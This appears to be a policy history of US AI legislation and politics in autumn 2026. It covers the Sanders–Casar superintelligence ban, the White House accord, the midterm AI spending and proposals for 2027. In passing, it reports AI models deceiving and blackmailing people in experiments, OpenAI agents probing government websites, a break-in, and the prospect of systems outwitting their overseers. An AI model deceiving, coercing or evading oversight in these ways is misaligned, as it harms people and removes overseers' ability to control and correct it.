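Sanders and Casar wanted to stop companies from building the most dangerous systems. They announced their bill on September 3 and introduced it on September 23. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. The bill is S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House (Landes, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*).

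The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI. According to Landes, the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. At the prices in the earlier example, that much computing costs about $14 million, so the pause would affect far more companies than the handful covered by the Kill Switch Act. Outside estimates put GPT-4, released in 2023, at roughly twice the threshold.

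The pause would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had written safety rules, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Companies would then need a federal charter to build advanced AI, and regulators could inspect their models and premises and question their employees. Developers would have to submit plans before starting work on a model and get the department's approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This is stricter than the license Altman proposed in 2023, because officials would see a company's plans before training began.

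People who violated the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", under which the government would cancel their charters and dissolve them, and they would have to surrender their technology for destruction. Sanders said he had modeled the penalties on those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

Casar also stressed a ban on what he called "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include a system's ability to help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. The bill would also prohibit "AI building AI", Casar's phrase for recursive self-improvement.

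### The case for the ban

Sanders said that if AI companies' leaders acknowledge they are losing control of their products, it is irresponsible to let them make those products more advanced. He feared a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic. His office told reporters that the major companies had promised to pause if their models became too hard to operate safely, but that none had taken "meaningful steps" to honor those promises.

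That last claim was too sweeping. On August 18 OpenAI had announced a two-week pause in some training of its latest models, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But the company restarted its largest planned training run ten days later and released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model yet, on the day Sanders announced his bill. By September 25 it had paused training again after its agents probed government websites, according to the Associated Press. Sanders could still reasonably say that OpenAI was free to end its pauses whenever it chose.

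Some of the people building these systems supported Sanders. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thought superintelligence could turn out either very well or very badly, and said that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking only for himself, thought the current path would most likely lead to "an existential catastrophe for humanity", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). They know the technology better than most members of Congress, and they were publicly disagreeing with their employers' business plans. But a few signatures are not enough to show what most of their colleagues think.

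The strongest argument for the ban is that it would apply before training starts. Every other bill before Congress would let a company build a dangerous model and then test it, report on it or switch it off. If a system could outwit its overseers, those steps might come too late. Someone who thinks this even moderately likely has good reason to want such a law.

### What counts as superintelligence

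The sponsors changed their definition within three weeks. The "match or exceed" wording in Sanders and Casar's summary dates from September 3, the day OpenAI released Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If he was right, that wording would arguably have banned a product already on sale.

By September 23, superintelligence meant AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity, according to the press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. A system that only matches human performance would no longer fall under the permanent ban, though the pause would probably still cover it.

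Officials would still have to decide what counts as a domain. If they divide intellectual work into ten fields and a model beats people in six, it exceeds people in most domains and is illegal. If they split each of the other four fields into three, the same model beats people in only six of 18 and is legal. They would also have to choose whether to compare the model with an average person or with the best expert. The second part of the definition is even harder to apply, because no laboratory can safely test whether a model could overthrow the government.

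Officials can test for the precursors, but the precursors may cover too much. In the experiments that Clark described to the House committee in 2025, models already on sale deceived and blackmailed people. If one such result is enough to trigger the ban, it could apply to most of the chatbots now in use, despite Casar's assurance that "no one is coming to take away your ChatGPT". Companies already use AI to write much of the code for its successors. Casar said the target was AI that develops new AI "instead of humans", so the ban should not cover a programmer's assistant, but it is unclear whether it would cover a hundred agents supervised by one engineer.

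### Enforcement, and China

A ban on nuclear weapons works partly because inspectors can look for uranium and the large plants that enrich it. A training run above 10²⁵ operations needs many chips and a lot of electricity, so it is hard to hide, though less so each year as chips improve. A finished model is much easier to hide because it is a file that someone can copy in minutes. Officials could order a company to destroy a model and watch the company erase its copies, but still not know whether an employee or a foreign spy had kept one.

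The length of the pause would also depend on the new department, whose leaders the president would nominate and the Senate would confirm. Either could prolong the pause for years by leaving those posts empty. A president who wanted the pause to end quickly could instead approve weak rules. Sanders and Casar's bill would therefore give the president great power over AI, and the president in September 2026 opposed the bill's purpose.

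The objection members heard most often was about China. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, opposed a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. If American companies are eight months ahead and the pause lasts 18 months, Chinese companies that keep up their pace could be ten months ahead when it ends. Export controls on chips might slow them but would not make up that difference by themselves.

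The US lead in AI is worth little to someone who mainly fears losing control of superintelligence, as Mark Beall argued in 2025. Even on that view, a pause in one country would stop only some of the laboratories that might cause the disaster. Sanders and Casar would require the government to seek international agreements, but they would start the pause without waiting for one.

Others wanted to start with an agreement with China. Ro Khanna, by then the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, called for one on "basic inspections and safety standards". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but preferred "a more measured approach". He had earlier urged Trump and Xi Jinping to reach an enforceable deal. When Xi visited Washington that week, the two governments agreed to set up a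 channel for discussing AI incidents and hold further talks. The channel and talks could help in an emergency, but they do not limit what either country may build.

### Companies that ask for rules

OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on September 9, Reuters reported. This was the company's third position since 2023, when Altman asked senators for a licensing agency. In 2025 he told them that government approval of new models would be disastrous.

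Employees at AI companies pressed for a slower pace in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". In an essay published on September 12, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together.

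Evaluators inside a company could see unreleased models and internal tests, which is where July's break-in began. Their usefulness would depend on who pays them, whether they can publish their findings, and what happens if the company ignores them. Coordinating the pace is harder for companies to do alone, because an agreement between competitors to hold back products looks a lot like a cartel and would probably need permission from Congress or the antitrust authorities. Without an agreement, each company has reason to fear that slowing down will lose it customers to competitors.

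On September 23, a few hours after Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, Altman and Amodei told the United Nations Security Council that they were willing to slow down, and they urged governments to agree on global rules.

Many people suspected that such appeals served the companies' own interests. David Sacks had been accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture for almost a year. The companies could benefit if a national law overrode stricter state laws, an outcome OpenAI had lobbied for in 2025. Complicated rules would cost small rivals proportionally more, and an agreed slowdown would protect whoever was ahead when it began. Sanders distrusted the same executives for a different reason, and said Congress could not let "a handful of Big Tech CEOs write their own rules".

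The suspicion fits some of the people involved better than others. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September before his shares in the company had vested, giving up money to warn that AI could kill everyone. Amodei and Altman lost nothing by publishing essays and making speeches, and both still ran companies that were racing to build more capable models. Supporting a specific bill with penalties that they would have to pay would be better evidence of sincerity than any general call for rules. Even so, a self-interested warning can be true, and the break-ins had happened regardless of the executives' motives.

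### Trump calls the danger a hoax

On September 14 Trump wrote on Truth Social that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "is a HOAX", and compared it to the investigations and impeachments he had faced. He asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that, "if strongly implemented, will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He had also said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

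Trump's question is a good one, but it conflicts with the view of his own adviser, Sacks, who thought Anthropic wanted regulation because it would hurt smaller competitors and help Anthropic. If strict rules would bankrupt the leading companies, as Trump believed, then those companies were not asking for rules out of greed, and the most likely remaining explanation is that they were worried.

The White House's argument had also changed since GPT-5. In August 2025 Sacks and Krishnan had dismissed the idea that AGI was imminent. On September 22, 2026, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that "we will only encourage superintelligence" and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

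Trump may not have meant what Sanders meant by "superintelligence". In the same speech, he said that federal documents would from then on use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" made the technology sound fake. A program to encourage super intelligence might therefore pay for software that reads X-rays. The change would not affect Sanders and Casar's ban, which depends on what a system can do, but it could easily confuse anyone comparing the bill with the president's plans.

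### The accord of September 29

A week later Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, hire an external auditor and make a board committee responsible for oversight, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord.

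Large companies already use these methods for their accounts. Federal law has long required publicly traded companies to hire outside auditors and keep internal accounting controls. In 2002 Congress strengthened those duties and created a body to inspect the auditors, and an executive who willfully certifies false accounts can now go to prison for up to 20 years. The accord follows the structure of those laws but has no comparable enforcement. Financial auditors also have detailed accounting standards to apply, whereas people still disagree about how to measure an AI model's safety.

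The accord is voluntary, so no court can enforce it, and a company can withdraw whenever keeping its promises becomes expensive. Trump called it "morally binding". Only Congress can legally impose such duties on private companies, but he could have asked it to do so. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would penalize a large developer that refused an audit.

The signatures may still have some legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, and it has often sued businesses for breaking their published privacy promises. It could try the same approach with a company that advertised an outside audit and never hired an auditor. But the commission would have to show that the broken promise had misled customers, and a company could avoid liability by promising very little. The day after the signing, an official confirmed to Reuters that the commission was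 already investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies.

After the accord, a member who did not want to vote for the FRONTIER Act could say that the companies had already agreed to audits. Supporters could answer that if six of the biggest AI companies accepted audits in principle, a law requiring them should not be very controversial.

### Jay Clayton's appointment

In September, Trump announced that he would create an AI Force and appoint a new AI czar. On October 4, he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead what he now called the Super Intelligence Force, according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). The White House had been without a czar since Sacks left the role in March.

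Unlike Sacks, Clayton was a corporate lawyer. During Trump's first term he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices companies' financial disclosures. That experience was useful for overseeing an agreement about controls and auditors. His intelligence post gave him access to secret assessments of foreign AI programs and kept him close to the president. But like Sacks, he had no power as czar to fine a company or stop a training run.

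The Kill Switch Act would give Clayton a formal role in shutdown decisions by requiring the secretary of homeland security to consult the director of national intelligence before ordering one. Until Congress passed such a law, Clayton could ask a company to stop, but the company could refuse.

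## November–December 2026: the midterm elections and plans for the next Congress

Democrats won control of the House and the Senate on November 3, 2026, a month after Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead the Super Intelligence Force. Two rival groups of AI executives and investors had spent more than $110 million on the elections. On the same day, voters in ten states decided local measures on data centers, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. The elections changed who would write AI law in 2027, although very little in the campaigns or the local measures was about AGI.

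### Two networks with opposite aims

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. In 2024 the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, spent more than $40 million against Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat, who lost his Senate seat. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building a huge fund, punishing opponents, and rewarding allies in both parties.

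Leading the Future, which wanted light federal regulation, adopted that method for AI in August 2025. Its backers included Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm where Sriram Krishnan had been a partner. Later that year, two former members of Congress launched Public First Action to oppose Leading the Future, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group*.

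Public First Action is a nonprofit that can run advertisements about AI policy, and the super PACs in its network support candidates. In February Anthropic (2026) gave it $20 million to promote transparency rules and chip export controls, and to oppose preemption unless Congress passed stronger safeguards of its own. Anthropic (2026) announced a second $20 million in July, writing that transparency was no longer enough and that governments should be able to slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe.

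Anthropic barred the group from using either gift to influence elections. This restricts the group's election spending less than it seems to, because if the group uses Anthropic's money for policy advertisements, it can spend more of other donors' money on candidates. Dario Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to the network's super PAC, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*.

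NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives these results for the two networks:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races still uncalled | 10 |

At least 85% of Leading the Future's candidates won, compared with 59% of Public First's. But Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats, who would have won without its help. It could still hope for access to them after the election.

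### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman, was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier models. He ran for a House seat in Manhattan on a platform that included independent safety tests for those models and a possible kill switch. By the June primary he was the only candidate Leading the Future had opposed, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*. The group spent more than $8 million against him. Its ads attacked him for having worked at Palantir, which sells data analysis software to the government. This choice of attack suggests that the group did not expect Manhattan Democrats to object to his views on regulating AI.

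Bores lost to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, by about 39% to 35%. All the AI committees together spent more than $27 million on the race. (Sledge counts $21.3 million for the two main networks alone.) Leading the Future spent $8 million of that, so the safety donors backing Bores must have spent about $19 million, more than twice as much. But Lasher also had at least $10 million in backing from Michael Bloomberg, the billionaire former mayor, which brought the outside money on his side to about $18 million, nearly equal to the amount on Bores's.

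Lasher also had the endorsements of Jerry Nadler, who held the seat, and Governor Kathy Hochul, who had signed Bores's bill into law. Some observers thought the attacks had helped Bores by making him better known. One race decided by four points is not enough evidence to tell whether the ads caused Bores's defeat.

The campaign may have been meant to frighten other legislators, but it had obvious drawbacks. A week after the primary, Public First Action announced that it had raised $20 million in ten days, and its organizers credited a backlash against the industry's spending (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). After OpenAI employees objected to what had happened to Bores, Brockman backed out of giving Leading the Future another $25 million. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson that he would not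 give again. The group did not gain an ally in Lasher either. In his victory speech, he told both networks, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

### The candidates who won, and what they owe

After the primaries, both networks spent much less on candidates. By Sledge's count, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. The largest late spending was on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on her and that she lost. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the election. However,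 Fairshake alone spent $166 million, so White's figures are mostly about crypto.

Brad Carson, a co-founder of Public First, called the elections "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". The winners his network helped include Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, and Scott Wiener, the state senator behind California's SB 53. Both can bring experience of drafting AI laws to a Congress that has passed few. But Leading the Future helped more winners than Public First did, 41 compared with ten.

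Those 41 may not vote as the group wants. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's top beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails". In Florida, the group spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship and endorsed state AI regulation. A legislator can accept help with an election and then follow the voters, especially if the donor's cause is unpopular. But a group that wants fewer laws needs only enough loyal members to stop a bill or weaken it.

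### The new majorities

On December 2, Democrats held 259 House seats and Republicans 173, with three undecided. Minnesota officials expected to certify a recount on December 8, and two Louisiana districts were to hold runoffs on December 12 (Skinner, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*, 2026). Democrats will therefore have between 259 and 262 seats; a majority requires 218. They had gained 45 seats by late November and also won the Senate, 56 to 44 (The Korea Times, *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats*, 2026).

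In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll with much the same result and concludes that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI.

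The 56% is weaker evidence than it looks because it combines two subjects. A retiree angry about her electricity bill and a programmer afraid of human extinction would both count toward it. Voters could also consider several issues major. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes data centers as a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial issue, and The Korea Times attributes the Democratic wave to high prices, the war with Iran and worries about corruption.

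The figure also does not show that AI changed many votes. Most Republicans told CBS that they did not want a new data center in their area, and most of them voted Republican anyway. Sherrod Brown won back a Senate seat in Ohio by 50% to 45.1% after calling his Republican opponent "the face of data centers". But Keith Durkin, a professor at Ohio Northern University, told FOX 2 Detroit that it was difficult to link candidates' defeats directly to data centers, because voters' complaints about the centers were part of a larger worry about the cost of living (*How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026)).

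Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. Because the question was about AI itself, the result is better evidence of a demand for regulation, though "harm" could mean lost jobs, cheating at school or an AI system that nobody can switch off. Members who want a law on AGI can say that the public distrusts AI companies, but not yet that it voted for such a law.

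### How many data center measures there were

News reports gave at least five different counts of the local votes against data centers. The most reliable is in Bonatesta (2026), *Voters favored limiting data center development*, which sorts the measures by type. Voters decided 41 measures on November 3 and favored limiting data centers in 40 of them. They approved 27 that restricted or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement.

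Some of the other counts are easy to explain:

- The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) gives "at least 33" of 41, which was an early count. Its headline is also wrong, because the votes were local and only five were for complete bans.
- Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) has "nearly 40" measures in all, which is a loose version of 41.
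- Crowell & Moring says that voters passed over 40 measures, but they passed 27. The rest of the victories came from voting no.
- NDTV Profit gives 43 cities, which is too many for November 3 alone, since four of the 41 measures were in the same town, Wilmington, Ohio. Voters had decided six other measures earlier in the year, and the 43 may include some of those.

FOX 2 Detroit reports 44 approved restrictions and credits a consulting firm, apparently Redbud Consulting, which published *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). That tracker excludes the earlier votes from its November count, so those votes do not explain the difference. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) gives the same figures as Bonatesta, 41 and 40.

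Most of the measures dealt with electricity, the size of buildings, farmland, tax incentives and residents' right to be consulted, not with what AI models might do. The most common approach in the Midwest was a cap on a data center's power demand, typically 25 megawatts. Such a cap protects the local grid but would not stop a developer from training a frontier model there. At 1.25 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 25 megawatts can run 20,000 chips. If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, as in the earlier example, they would reach the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 145 days.

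Some candidates did connect the two subjects. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan by opposing local data centers, also called for a pause on AI development. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia described technology billionaires who build bunkers and warn that their own products could wipe out humanity.

Congress responded first to the complaint about electricity bills. On November 9, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill from Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican, that would direct federal energy regulators to protect households from the cost of supplying power to data centers. The Senate still had to vote on final passage. No bill on AGI or loss of control had received close to 73 votes.

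### A caucus, and a fight over a committee

In November George Whitesides, a California Democrat, joined Don Beyer and Nathaniel Moran in launching the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which already had more than two dozen members from both parties. They plan to help write AI bills, investigate when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, and advise Congress on what they find.

A caucus is a voluntary group, so it cannot subpoena documents or send a bill to the floor. After an incident like July's break-in at Hugging Face, its members would depend on their contacts in companies and intelligence agencies to tell them the truth. They could still help by giving other members of Congress a reliable account within days, before each side settled on its own version.

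A select committee, which a chamber sets up for a particular subject, could do more. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, the New York Democrat in line to become speaker, declined to rule out a select committee on AI. Semafor reported in November that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions.

Obernolte and Trahan had split up their June draft because, under the existing arrangement, as many as eight committees would have handled it. A select committee would solve that problem only if the House let it write legislation. If it could only hold hearings, like the select committee on China, the same committees would still have to approve the bill. The incoming chairs can also argue that their staffs already know the agencies that would have to enforce the bill.

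Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, supported a joint House-Senate committee on AI. He ran against Chuck Schumer for party leader and lost on December 1. Schumer, who organized the 2023 AI forums, has not taken a position on the idea.

### Proposals for 2027

The FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act, Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill, and the proposed ban on superintelligence will all lapse on January 3 unless they become law first. Ted Lieu plans to push for his kill switch bill again. Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte on her rewrite of the FRONTIER Act. According to Politico, the rewrite would add audits of companies that use AI systems to build their successors.

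Ro Khanna is planning a Human Control Over AI Act. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until a series of federal safeguards was in place. AI company employees could face criminal penalties under the bill for deploying an unauthorized system or disabling its technical safeguards. The bill would also create an offense of "crimes against humanity" for deploying a model that results in the destruction of civilian populations.

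The first part depends on the meaning of "capable". People still ran Anthropic's research, but METR had just found that AI was already speeding it up. Khanna would have to decide whether a model that does half the work is capable of improving itself or is only a very good assistant. The penalties for disabling safeguards would need an exception for testers, who often switch safeguards off to learn what a model could do without them. The offense of destroying civilian populations would be little use as a punishment, since a prosecutor could bring the charge only after the catastrophe. It might make an engineer refuse to release a model, but the penalties for unauthorized deployment already do that.

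Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic senator-elect from Michigan, also wants to ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. His framework builds on the Sanders–Casar bill and includes an independent safety agency and mandatory reporting of breaches.

Maria Cantwell's framework would impose less on companies but may matter more, because she is the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat and in line to succeed Ted Cruz as its chair. That committee received Hawley and Blumenthal's bill in 2025. Her framework would require developers to promptly report serious incidents, including loss of control over AI agents, failures of critical safeguards and "unsafe recursive self-improvement". A company that judged its own automated research safe might conclude it had nothing to report, so a bill based on her framework should define what makes such research unsafe.

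Wiener wants federal safety standards with independent verification and fines for violations. He also wants to protect employees who report dangers, and to revive the U.S. Digital Service, a team of government technologists, to advise agencies on AI. Much of this resembles the FRONTIER Act, though the bill's July version would have overridden parts of the California law he wrote.

Beyer also released an outline of an AI bill in November with Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. Maloy, whom Public First supported, has already introduced legislation on testing AI systems for nuclear risks. Republicans who share her views will be important in 2027 because a Democratic bill will need Republican votes.

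### Chips in the defense bill

The outgoing Congress may still pass limits on chip exports through the NDAA for fiscal year 2027. By December 1, members were circulating revised text based on four bills. One of them, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China and stop Chinese users from accessing them remotely. Speaker Mike Johnson and Jeffries supported adding chip restrictions, but negotiators had not agreed on final text.

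A scandal at Nvidia had strengthened the case for chip limits. In October, the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of Megaspeed was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, had bought many Nvidia chips. Huang acknowledged an affair with the former executive and resigned on November 12. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied its members. Lau and colleagues say the reinstatement added momentum to the push for chip limits.

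Members also had a less personal reason. According to licensing records, by May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia said it had since stopped sending its H200 chips to China. In November the department issued an interim rule to close a loophole that let Chinese companies rent restricted chips in data centers abroad. A later commerce secretary could withdraw that rule, but only Congress could repeal a ban in the defense bill.

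Even if the export limits become law, they will mainly help the United States in its race with China. An export ban does not require American companies to use any of their extra lead for testing.

### What Democrats can do without the president

From January, Democratic chairs will choose which bills get hearings and which witnesses to call, and their committees will be able to issue subpoenas. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, suggested on election night that there would be a great many subpoenas. Democrats have promised to investigate the chip exports, and they and outside groups have shown interest in how AI companies disclose safety incidents.

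Subpoenas could be particularly useful for investigating loss of control, because the companies hold the best evidence. Anthropic removed from METR's November report much of what METR had found most informative, and OpenAI has the records of what its agents did in July. A committee could demand the removed material and the records and read them in private. A company cannot normally refuse Congress just because a document is commercially valuable. Enforcing a subpoena against the administration is slower. If an official ignores one, the House or Senate can vote to hold the official in contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and a civil lawsuit can take years.

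Democrats can also block bills, including a ban on state AI laws. Such a ban cannot pass either chamber over the majority's objection, so Republicans will no longer be able to add one to a budget or defense bill on their own. Trump's lawsuits against states can continue because they don't depend on a new law.

AI will compete with other issues for attention. The Democrats' agenda for their first 100 days focuses on the cost of living and includes reversing Medicaid cuts and restoring health insurance tax credits. Jeffries named affordability, health care and immigration as the issues voters would be angry about if Congress failed to act, according to CBS News' *Democrats reach historic House majority not seen since 1992*.

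Making companies test a model, report a loss of control or stop a training run requires a law, and so does giving CAISI more money or creating a new agency. Such a law needs Trump's signature unless Congress can override his veto. The votes needed, if every member votes, are:

| Step | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a contested bill | 218, which Democrats have | 60, so at least four Republicans |
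| Override a veto | 290, so 28 to 31 Republicans | 67, so at least 11 Republicans |

Democrats could win over four Republican senators. Hawley has sponsored a testing bill with Blumenthal and a bill with the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy that would make companies liable for hacking by their AI agents. Winning over eleven would be much harder, because they would have to defy a president of their own party who calls the danger a hoax. Democrats' best chance of passing a binding rule is probably to put it in a bill that Trump wants or needs, such as the next defense bill or one that funds the government. He could still refuse to sign the bill until they took the rule out.
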